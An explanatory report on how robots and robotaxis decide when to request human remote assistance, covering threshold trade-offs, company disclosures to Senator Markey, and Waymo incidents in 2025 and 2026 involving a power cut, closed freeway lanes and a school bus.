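The rule treats each request as separate, but an unnecessary request can make people less likely to answer the next one. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarizes earlier research in which frequent false alarms lowered operators' trust, slowed their reactions and made them less likely to respond. Researchers call this the cry-wolf phenomenon.

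*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* describes an experiment in which two groups of 15 care providers responded to alarms from medical devices. One group used the default settings. The other used settings adjusted to the patients' conditions, which produced fewer alarms, and answered a larger share of them. Across both groups, people who felt a heavier workload tended to answer a smaller share, and workload accounted for 29 percent of the variation. The experiment doesn't show whether people stopped believing the alarms or simply had too many to answer.

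Evidence from driving is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes an experiment on spotting road hazards in which the warnings sometimes missed a hazard and sometimes sounded without one. Participants ignored them whether their reliability was high or low. The paper cites simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, and others in which they made little difference. In one study, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

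For the fleet of robots, a lower response rate could cancel the benefit of a looser threshold. If people answered 90 percent of the requests at the tested threshold, they would respond to 115 of the 200 failures. To respond to as many failures at the looser threshold, they would have to answer at least 68 percent of 2,130 requests a day.

### Fixing a help budget or a failure rate

When developers cannot assign numerical penalties to failures and requests, they can limit how often the robot may ask, as in ThriftyDAgger, or how often it may fail, as in KnowNo, and minimize the other. Franc and colleagues proved that, for a classifier that may decline to answer, the best strategy in both cases is to decline when its expected loss is above a threshold. The same is true in Chow's version, which uses explicit penalties. Developers who disagree about whether to limit requests or failures could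 therefore use the same monitor, and sometimes even the same threshold.

The choice matters when conditions change. Suppose the fleet moves to unfamiliar kitchens and would now fail 4 percent of its tasks without help, while the monitor works as well as before. Straight lines between the rows of the threshold table give these estimates:

| Policy | Requests a day | Silent failures a day |
|---|---|---|
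| Before the move | 618 | 72 |
| Keep the number of requests fixed | 618 | 168 |
| Keep the number of silent failures fixed | 2,040 | 72 |

One reason to set a fixed budget for help requests is that the number of helpers is often the limit. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes a cap on declined cases as suitable when nobody can give them a precise cost and the bottleneck is how fast people can process them. An operator with staff for about 600 requests a day gains little from a robot that makes 2,040, because most will wait in a queue until help is too late. But under a fixed budget, silent failures can more than double while the number of requests stays the same, so the operator can't detect the increase from the request count.

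A fixed limit on the failure rate protects the people around the robot, who have no reason to accept more accidents just because the operator is short of staff. But the operator then cannot control how many requests come in. The limit also holds only if someone answers every request correctly and in time, which becomes less likely as requests increase.

An operator that keeps both limits has to run fewer tasks. In the unfamiliar kitchens, staff who can answer 618 requests a day could support only about 3,000 tasks at the old rate of silent failures, unless developers improved the monitor or the robots.

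## How robotaxis and delivery robots decide to call remote assistance

Robotaxi companies also have to limit requests to no more than their staff can answer. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 people on duty worldwide to help them, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). These people provide remote assistance, answering vehicles' requests from a distance, usually by giving advice rather than driving.

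Much of the public evidence about requests for remote assistance comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who sent the same questions to seven companies. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote helpers for Aurora's driverless trucks with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility also replied by letter. They described who may help a vehicle and how, but withheld most of the information that would show when and how often a vehicle asks for help.

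### One request, from the cones to the answer

In Waymo's *Fleet response*, a 2024 explanation of the system, the company gives the example of a construction site where cones stand in an unusual pattern. Together with Waymo's letter to Markey, it allows the request to be followed step by step:

1. The car detects the cones and sends a question, such as which lane they are meant to close.
2. Software passes the question to a free agent who holds a certificate for that kind of request.
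3. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed.
4. The agent marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
5. The car compares the answer with what its sensors show at that moment, and follows it, delays or rejects it.
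6. The agent goes back to the pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

The car keeps reassessing the scene after it asks for help. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers, for example because the traffic ahead has moved. In one of the company's videos, an agent proposes a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, and the agent proposes that it rejoin the road.

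Waymo gives the typical one-way transmission delay as 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The whole exchange, including the agent's time to look and respond, takes "a matter of seconds". At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 56 metres in five seconds. An answer is therefore more likely to be out of date because the agent needed time to think than because the network was slow. A car that needs an answer before it reaches an obstacle, such as traffic cones, has to ask early, slow down or stop.

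If remote assistance does not solve the problem, the car may stop. Sometimes it can start driving again on its own, and sometimes Waymo has to send someone to drive it away.

Motional's cars follow a different order. According to the company's letter, the car first comes to a safe stop, then sends the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get around a blocked pickup area. A single plan is quick to check, but offering only one may steer the agent towards approving it. KnowNo partly avoided this problem by listing every option it could not rule out.

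### What makes a car ask

None of the seven companies told Markey what score or threshold triggers a request. Waymo treated its system's boundaries, incident logs and operating manuals as confidential. The companies do name situations in which their vehicles ask for help. The table also includes Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, which described its requests in CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023).

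| Situation | Company | What the vehicle needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual cones or road closure | Waymo, Aurora | Which lane is open, or how to respond |
| Blocked path | Waymo, Cruise, Motional | A way around |
| Object it cannot identify | Cruise | The object's identity |
| Dead traffic lights | Waymo | Confirmation that it can proceed |
| Emergency vehicles or an emergency scene | Waymo, Motional | Context, or where to move or stop |
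| Manoeuvre outside its approved driving behaviour | May Mobility | Approval |
| Possible collision | Waymo | Confirmation that it happened |
| Possible passenger or mess in the cabin | Waymo | Someone to look |
| Passenger's request for help | Tesla | A conversation over the car's speakers |

Tesla's helpers can also lock or unlock the doors and reboot the car's systems, so some requests probably concern doors and faults. Tesla's letter does not list these as triggers, however.

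Some of these requests follow from a rule. May Mobility's agents suggest or approve choices that may take a vehicle beyond its approved driving behaviour, so the vehicle seems to request help because of the kind of manoeuvre, however confident its software is. Waymo's software alerts an agent when it detects a collision, but the car is designed to pull over whether or not the agent confirms the collision.

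It is less clear what makes a robotaxi ask for help at a dead traffic light. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat dead lights as four-way stops but may occasionally ask for confirmation. It introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. If the cars ask only occasionally, a dead light alone does not trigger a request, and Waymo has not published what else does. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests piled up faster than agents could answer them. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

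Other requests seem to depend on the car's uncertainty. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles still need help from distant humans* (2018) reported that a Waymo car could contact a person for advice when it was unsure what to do. Motional's *Smart Choices* says the company's cars can connect to an agent whenever they are uncertain how to proceed safely and legally. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program such vehicles to stop when they are unsure.

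In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) describes how a well-designed system might behave at a construction site. Some cones are out of line and others have fallen over, so the software has low confidence in its judgement of which lane is open, and it asks for help. Waymo has not confirmed that its cars use a confidence score. It wrote in its letter that a car may ask about an ambiguous situation "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", so low confidence is not the only reason a Waymo car asks. (The ADS, or automated driving system, is the software that drives.)

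Without more detail, outsiders cannot tell whether a company calibrates its cars' uncertainty, as KnowNo's developers did, or sets a limit by hand. They also cannot tell whether any of the cars has a separate failure monitor that decides when to ask for help.

Rules can catch some of the silent failures that a confidence threshold misses. A car that has to confirm every unusual manoeuvre with a person will ask even when it is wrongly confident, but only if it recognizes the manoeuvre as unusual. Rules also work badly when something affects a whole city, because many cars meet the same condition and ask for help at once.

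Companies can also make a car ask early. Cruise's cars often started a session before it was certain that they would need help, and many resolved the problem before a person had looked at it. If the car withdraws its request before anyone opens it, the false alarm takes up almost none of the agents' time, and if the car does need help, the agent is already looking. Early requests make sense under the cost rule *p × h × F > c* because they raise the chance that help works and lower the cost of asking.

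### What the helpers at four companies may do

Most companies say their remote assistants cannot drive the vehicles, but the limits on their role differ by company. The figures for Cruise are from 2023, and the rest are from 2026.

| Company | Who starts a request | What a helper can do | Helpers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The car | Answer questions, choose a lane, propose a path | About 70 for a fleet of 3,000 |
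| Cruise | The car | Confirm that it can proceed, identify objects, help with the route | About 1 for every 15–20 driverless cars |
| Tesla | The car or a passenger | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car forward or back and, as a last resort, drive it slowly | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | The car | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Not disclosed |

Tesla gives its helpers the most control. As a last resort, they can drive the car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, but only if it is moving at 2 miles an hour or less when they take over and its software grants them access. Tesla says this lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for emergency services or its own staff. Software assigns helpers to requests, so they cannot connect to a car whenever they like.

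At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said that nobody outside the vehicle could access the controls for "go, stop, steer" (Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). But seven weeks later, Tesla wrote in its letter that helpers could take direct control. The two statements are compatible only if Moravy meant that remote commands have to pass through the car's own software.

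If a Waymo car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training.

Zoox's remote operators cannot drive its cars either, but they can switch off autonomous mode. In its guide for emergency services, Zoox (2025) says that only a remote operator or its support team at the scene can do this, so a police officer who wants to be sure that the car will not move has to call the company.

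Zoox also monitors how busy its helpers are. If requests approach the limit, it can bring in more staff, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. Reducing the number of cars protects the quality of the answers, as giving the kitchen robots fewer tasks does, but passengers wait longer for a ride.

### How often the cars ask

Cruise is the only one of these companies to have published a request rate, and it did so during a dispute. The company grounded its driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. The next month, the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle and that, according to two people familiar with its operations, the workers stepped in every 2.5 to five miles (reproduced in Nexa, 2023).

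Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that the figure counted how often cars started sessions, including sessions that ended before a person looked. A spokesperson told CNBC that a session began every four to five miles and that cars spent 2 to 4 percent of their time in sessions. Staff answered more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds.

The two ways of describing the rate are consistent, though they give very different impressions. A car averaging 10 miles an hour in city traffic would start a session every 24 to 30 minutes. If sessions took up two to four percent of that time, each would last between about half a minute and just over a minute. With one helper for every 15 to 20 cars, helpers would have been busy 30 to 80 percent of the time if they had attended every session from start to finish. The real share was lower because many sessions needed no helper.

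The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle covers the whole operations staff, so it is consistent with one remote assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 cars.

Vogt argued that the rate was already so low that reducing it further would save little money. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argued that a few requests an hour had little to do with safety and did not make the business unviable. Cars that ask for help often can still drive safely if the answers are good, but the request rate doesn't show how many failures the answers prevented or how many times a car should have asked and did not. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, told CNBC that she would want to know whether cars in collisions had called for help.

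Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but this ratio is weak evidence that its cars rarely need help. The 3,000 cars are the whole fleet, not the number on the road at any one time, and the 70 agents include a team that handles collisions and towing.

Comparing staff with distance is more informative. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty day and night work 11,760 hours a week, or about 10.6 seconds per mile. If the cars had asked for help as often as Cruise's, every four to five miles, agents would have had 42 to 53 seconds for each request. Since most requests end without an answer and the rest take seconds, 70 agents could have handled this rate, at least if requests had arrived evenly through the day. The same staffing would also fit a rate ten times lower, with agents waiting for most of their shifts. The staffing figures therefore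 limit how much help the cars could have received, but we can't tell from them how often the cars asked.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers intervened. Waymo said the figures would help competitors and that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its software. May Mobility said that companies measure requests differently, so comparisons could be misleading. The last two objections have some merit, because a company whose cars ask for help early will have more requests than one whose cars ask only when stuck. But a company could address them by publishing separate figures for requests started, requests that reached a person, answers that changed the car's plan and answers that the car rejected.

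Waymo says its cars make materially fewer requests per mile than they used to. This could mean that the cars handle more situations correctly or that the company has raised the threshold for asking. Only a count of the failures in which cars did not ask for help would distinguish these explanations.

Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions concerning unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent by 2026. It credits better lane changes and avoidance. If other requests stayed as common as before, obstacle requests fell by more than 99 percent. If the total number of requests stayed the same, obstacle requests fell by 93 percent and all other requests became more than nine times as common. Without the totals, outsiders cannot tell how much less help Motional's cars need.

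### Trucks and sidewalk robots

Aurora, which hauls goods on highways in self-driving trucks, described its remote assistance in its answers to Senator Markey's questions. A truck requests help in certain situations, such as an unusual road closure, and a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania replies with information or advice. The truck acts on the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. Aurora requires that a truck remain safe if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway, but it does not say how often requests go unanswered.

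Markey did not write to companies that run small sidewalk delivery robots, such as Starship, Serve and Coco, so his inquiry provides no intervention rates or limits on helpers for them. Under the cost rule, road crossings seem a natural place for these robots to ask for help, because waiting on the sidewalk carries little risk, while a mistake in the road could cause a collision.

However, always asking at crossings could take up a lot of a helper's time. If a 20-minute delivery includes six crossings and each check takes 15 seconds, the checks would take 90 seconds per trip, so one helper could support at most 13 robots, even with no gaps between requests. Requiring checks only at busy crossings or those without traffic lights would let each helper support more robots, but the company would then depend on the robot or its map to identify those crossings correctly.

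### Advice or driving?

Waymo calls its agents' work "advice, not control". Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said at the Senate hearing that agents provide guidance and that the car is always in charge of the dynamic driving task, meaning the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and responding to the road. Waymo's letter says that requests for assistance are not meant to help a car avoid a collision, because the car brakes and swerves by itself.

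Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that being in charge of driving is different from doing all of it. If a car requests help identifying the colour of a traffic light and a person answers, that person has done part of the driving. He says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. Peña had called the agent's answer "just one additional input", but Koopman notes that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just an input to a computer.

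Koopman suggests that a Waymo car might briefly drop from Level 4 to Level 2 automation when it asks for help. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human backup. At Level 2, it steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road. SAE J3016, the standard that defines these levels, allows a car to change level during a trip. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) predicts that robotaxis will still need human drivers throughout this decade, and says companies should aim to reduce the human role without making the service less safe.

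Miller defends remote assistance as a sensible response to uncertainty, since the alternative is for cars to freeze or carry on with unwarranted confidence. He compares remote agents to air traffic controllers, who help without steering. But the comparison also supports Koopman, because a controller who gives a wrong instruction can cause a crash without touching the controls.

The companies' main safeguard is that the car can reject bad advice. How well this works depends on whether the car can check the advice. If a remote agent proposes a path that a cyclist is blocking, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the car asks what colour a traffic light is because it cannot tell, it has little evidence for rejecting a wrong answer.

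Suppose agents answer 1,000 requests and get ten wrong. If all ten wrong answers are proposed paths with something in the way, and the car detects nine of the obstacles, it follows one wrong answer. If all ten are about lights the car could not read, it might follow nearly all of them. Markey's office doubts the safeguard of having cars check agents' answers because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

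In 2025, TÜV SÜD, a certification organization, audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. That guidance defines remote assistance as information or advice that leaves the driving to the software. The audit, which also covered agents' training, is useful evidence that they are not driving by remote control. But it applied the industry's own definition, which Koopman disputes. Even an agent who only gives information can determine whether a car enters a junction safely.

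About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office considers those licences inadequate for people who influence cars on American roads. Waymo replies that it trains the agents in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to its staff in the United States. Miller thinks the criticism of remote assistance itself is mistaken, but agrees that having helpers in another country makes accountability and oversight harder.

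The acceptable delay depends on whether helpers drive the car or only advise it. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Information from Motional's cars takes about that long to reach the agent, and May Mobility's worst case is 500 milliseconds. Such delays may be harmless if helpers only advise a stationary car. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance, and it announced a bill that would regulate the delay, helpers' locations and qualifications, and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

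## Robotaxi requests that came too often, never came or were answered wrongly, 2025 and 2026

Senator Markey could not get the companies to say how often their cars ask for help, but there are documents on several cases in which asking went wrong. During a San Francisco power cut, cars asked so often that nobody could keep up. On closed freeways, there is no sign that they asked at all. A remote agent gave a car the wrong answer beside a school bus in Austin. All these cases involve Waymo, which has a large fleet and has had to file several recalls, so they don't show that its rivals' cars do better.

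### Too many requests in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could cross junctions with dark traffic lights by themselves, but they sometimes asked a human agent for confirmation first. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped well early in the outage. The Voice of San Francisco reported that more cars made these checks as the evening went on, and the agents fell behind.

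A car that is waiting for an answer usually stands still. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car may account for several of these stoppages. Video played at a hearing showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

City dispatchers trying to get Waymo's cars moved made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

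An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 agents, who each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once an hour, independently of the others. That makes about 17 requests a minute, enough to keep eight agents busy. Chance variation hardly matters, because more than 30 requests would arrive in only about one minute in a thousand.

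When the traffic lights go out, each car meets a dark one every minute and asks for confirmation at one in ten. If no car had to wait, the agents would receive nearly 100 requests a minute. They can still answer only 40, so the queue grows until cars wait so long that they send just 40 requests a minute. Each car then drives for ten minutes, stops, and waits 15 minutes for an answer. At any moment, about 600 of the 1,000 cars are stopped in the road.

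If the cars asked for help at one dark traffic light in 30 instead, about 33 requests a minute would come in and the 20 agents could keep up. They could also keep up if the company took half the cars off the road and the rest asked a little less often. Hiring enough agents for the worst evening would be expensive, since it would take about 50, while eight are enough on a normal day.

If each car applies the cost rule *p × h × F > c* alone, a car at a dark junction can account for the half minute that its question takes from an agent, but not the delay that the question adds for every car behind it in the queue. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, makes a similar point about the streets in a piece for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance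 treats each car as independent.

Koopman told Fortune that the trouble was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete. Waymo chose the confirmation checks deliberately and says they had worked in smaller outages, but it had not matched them to the size of its fleet.

During the outage, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. A later software update gives cars information about power cuts, which eliminates many of their requests to human agents but also removes a check on their decisions. Losing that check matters more if agents often told cars to wait when they were about to go, but Waymo's account did not include how often this happened. If agents nearly always agreed with the car, most of the checks were false alarms and dropping them does little harm.

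Waymo was slow to release numbers on its stalled cars. In January 2026 its representative told the California Public Utilities Commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo apologized and promised changes at the March hearing, but the supervisors doubted that these were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

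Both sides did accept that Waymo relied too much on emergency workers to move its disabled cars, according to the summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo had already needed such help on 30 August 2025, when a grass fire closed Interstate 280 south of the city and a highway patrol officer had to take over one of its cars, as The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) reported.

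### Closed lanes and no sign of a request

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways without drivers in November 2025. Its record at closed lanes comes mainly from two recall notices. The first is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo filed the other in November, and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in a Vietnamese newspaper, summarizes it. Together they list 24 entries:

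| Date in 2026 | Cars | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Reviewed it with the next five |
| 19 April | 5 | The same, also in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars responded to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software |
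| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered a work zone marked with cones | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

Waymo says the cars that entered construction zones in May either failed to recognize them or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, described something like the second case to a local television station. In *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026), he recalls that his car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up while a patrol car chased it.

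Waymo does not state in the June notice whether any of the 13 cars asked for help. If a car failed to recognize the roadworks, it probably did not ask. Suppose a car scores its own uncertainty from 0 to 1 and asks for help above 0.3. It scores a dark traffic light at 0.4, so it asks. It mistakes a gap between two cones for an open lane and scores it 0.02, like any other open lane. To make the car ask at the cones, the company would have to lower the threshold below 0.02, and its cars would then ask about almost every lane they entered.

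A threshold that made the cars ask for help less often would have helped in the power cut. The freeway case needed one that made them ask more often, but that threshold would not be usable. The only direct remedies for a misread scene are better recognition and a warning that doesn't depend on the car's own judgement. Waymo's June remedy included both. The new software recognizes construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. Staff also made changes to identify planned roadworks in advance, which can keep a car out of a closed lane even if it would have misread the cones.

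A car that recognizes the cones but ranks another hazard above them might have reason to ask for help, but little time to do so. At 65 miles an hour it covers about 145 metres in five seconds, roughly the time an agent might need to look and answer. The request may therefore come only after the mistake, so the June software slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and Waymo gave its agents more ability to help after a car has entered one.

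In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop even after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The entries were also clustered, with at least 18 of the 24 happening on four days if the eight in the autumn include the three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November. Seven cars running the same software can all mistake the same gap for an open lane. Human drivers misread cones too, but one driver's mistake does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it. An operator could warn every car nearby as soon as one has gone wrong, but only if somebody notices the first case, because a car that does not detect its mistake does not report it.

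### An officer hidden by traffic

Software can also read a scene correctly and then lose track of it. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car came to a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. It stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then hid the officer from its view. When the traffic cleared, the junction looked empty, and the car moved forward without a signal and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. These details come from summaries of Waymo's recall notice by AutoSpies (*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, 2026) and Tiền Phong.

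A federal crash report for Austin that month probably describes the same collision, though the date is blacked out in the copy published as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). According to the report, the car had stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic and set off once cross-traffic had cleared. It was moving at 8 miles an hour, and nobody reported an injury.

Neither account mentions a request for help. Waymo found that its software did not retain an officer's command while the officer was out of sight. By then the car was facing an ordinary clear junction, so a novelty score of the kind that FIPER and FAIL-Detect use would not have flagged it. A simple rule might have worked better, such as having the car ask a human agent whenever it loses sight of an officer whose last visible signal was to stop. Waymo instead changed the software, starting in mid-September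 and finishing on 6 November. It says that this is the only collision it has linked to the fault.

### The road block and California's freeway ban

On the day that update was finished, another robotaxi came upon a California Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, in this case so that other officers could clear debris. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the manoeuvre puzzled him when he first encountered it as a driver, but that he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol cars.

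Video from the front row of traffic shows the Waymo car edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. An officer then swerved into the gap. The car also used the shoulder briefly, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, before it dropped back and stayed with the other traffic.

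It is unknown whether the car asked for help. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the highway patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident, and that Waymo had not yet replied to questions. Potter adds that the officers and the car's remote operators did not coordinate, but a car can send a question to an agent without the police knowing. The car hesitates in the video, but it could equally have been waiting for an answer or working out a new path by itself.

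California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited the road block and the three cars near Burlingame the day before the road block, and found that the repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

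This was the second halt of the year. Waymo had returned to the freeways from 25 June with its new software, and the autumn entries happened while that software was in use. Waymo tightened its conditions on 6 November, but three entries still happened on 9 November. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Koopman as welcoming firmer action from the state than before.

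On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The remedy for the junctions was already in place. For closed lanes, the only remedy so far was to stay off freeways, and Waymo said on 20 November that it was still working on a better one, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California will lift its freeway ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As far as its public statements show, the state has not asked for evidence about when the cars call for help.

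### The wrong answer beside a school bus

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing lights then determined that they were blocking it, and drove on to make room. Waymo knew of 12 citations from this fault. It sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars in November and filed a recall in December (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). It reported no collisions, and its description of the fault involves no remote agent.

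The Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses and asked the company to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the federal regulator, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would do so.

The next case was different, because the car did ask. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and issues safety recommendations, set out the sequence in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

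1. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus.
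5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The account is preliminary, and the investigators have not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the agent gave that answer. The agent's location shows that moving the work back from the Philippines would not by itself prevent such mistakes.

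The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could apply to either one. If the car asked only whether the stop arm was out, it could compare the answer directly with its own camera images.

How far should a car trust such an answer? Suppose it is 90 percent sure that the signals are active and that agents answer this kind of question correctly 95 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

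(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

The chance that children are crossing is nearly one in three, and waiting would cause only a short delay, so the car should wait or ask another agent. If a second agent, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, also answered "No", the chance would fall to about 2 percent. If the car had started out only 50 percent sure that children were crossing, a single "No" would have lowered the chance to 5 percent.

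The investigators have not published the Waymo car's confidence level. The car could have rejected the agent's answer, but it went ahead while the school bus's stop arms were still out. Either its own evidence was weak, though strong enough to have made it stop, or the software gave the agent's answer too much weight.

The safety board is also looking at a later case from 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), another from 25 March. In November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 software correction had failed, because most of the violations it is examining came after the correction. The public record does not show how many of these cars asked an agent first. This matters for the remedy, because correcting the car's judgement would not prevent cases in which the car stopped properly and a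 person told it to go on.

### The crash record and the missing request logs

Despite these cases, Waymo's safety record looks good. The company claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, over the miles its cars have driven without anyone at the wheel. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, also told a television station that the data show autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers. In Austin, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars, and the sixth, a Waymo, was the only one known to have stopped first.

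Crash rates are a poor measure of the faults described here, though. A car that blocks a fire truck for ten minutes adds nothing to them, and neither does one that drives at speed through a work zone with no worker in its path. None of the 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn led to a collision. But if each entry had carried a 24 percent chance of one, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 11 safely, so the lack of collisions is weak evidence of how dangerous the entries were. Most of Waymo's miles are also on city streets, and a good record there does not show how its cars behave beside a closed freeway lane. Investigators are still examining some of the collisions in that record, including one in January 2026 in which a car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

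Federal investigators published both the car's question and the agent's answer in the school bus case, the only one of these cases in which the public can read both. For the 24 closed-lane entries, the road block and the hidden officer, Waymo has not said whether the cars sent requests, when they sent them or what the agents replied. It also has not published how often its agents answer wrongly or how often its cars follow wrong answers instead of rejecting them.
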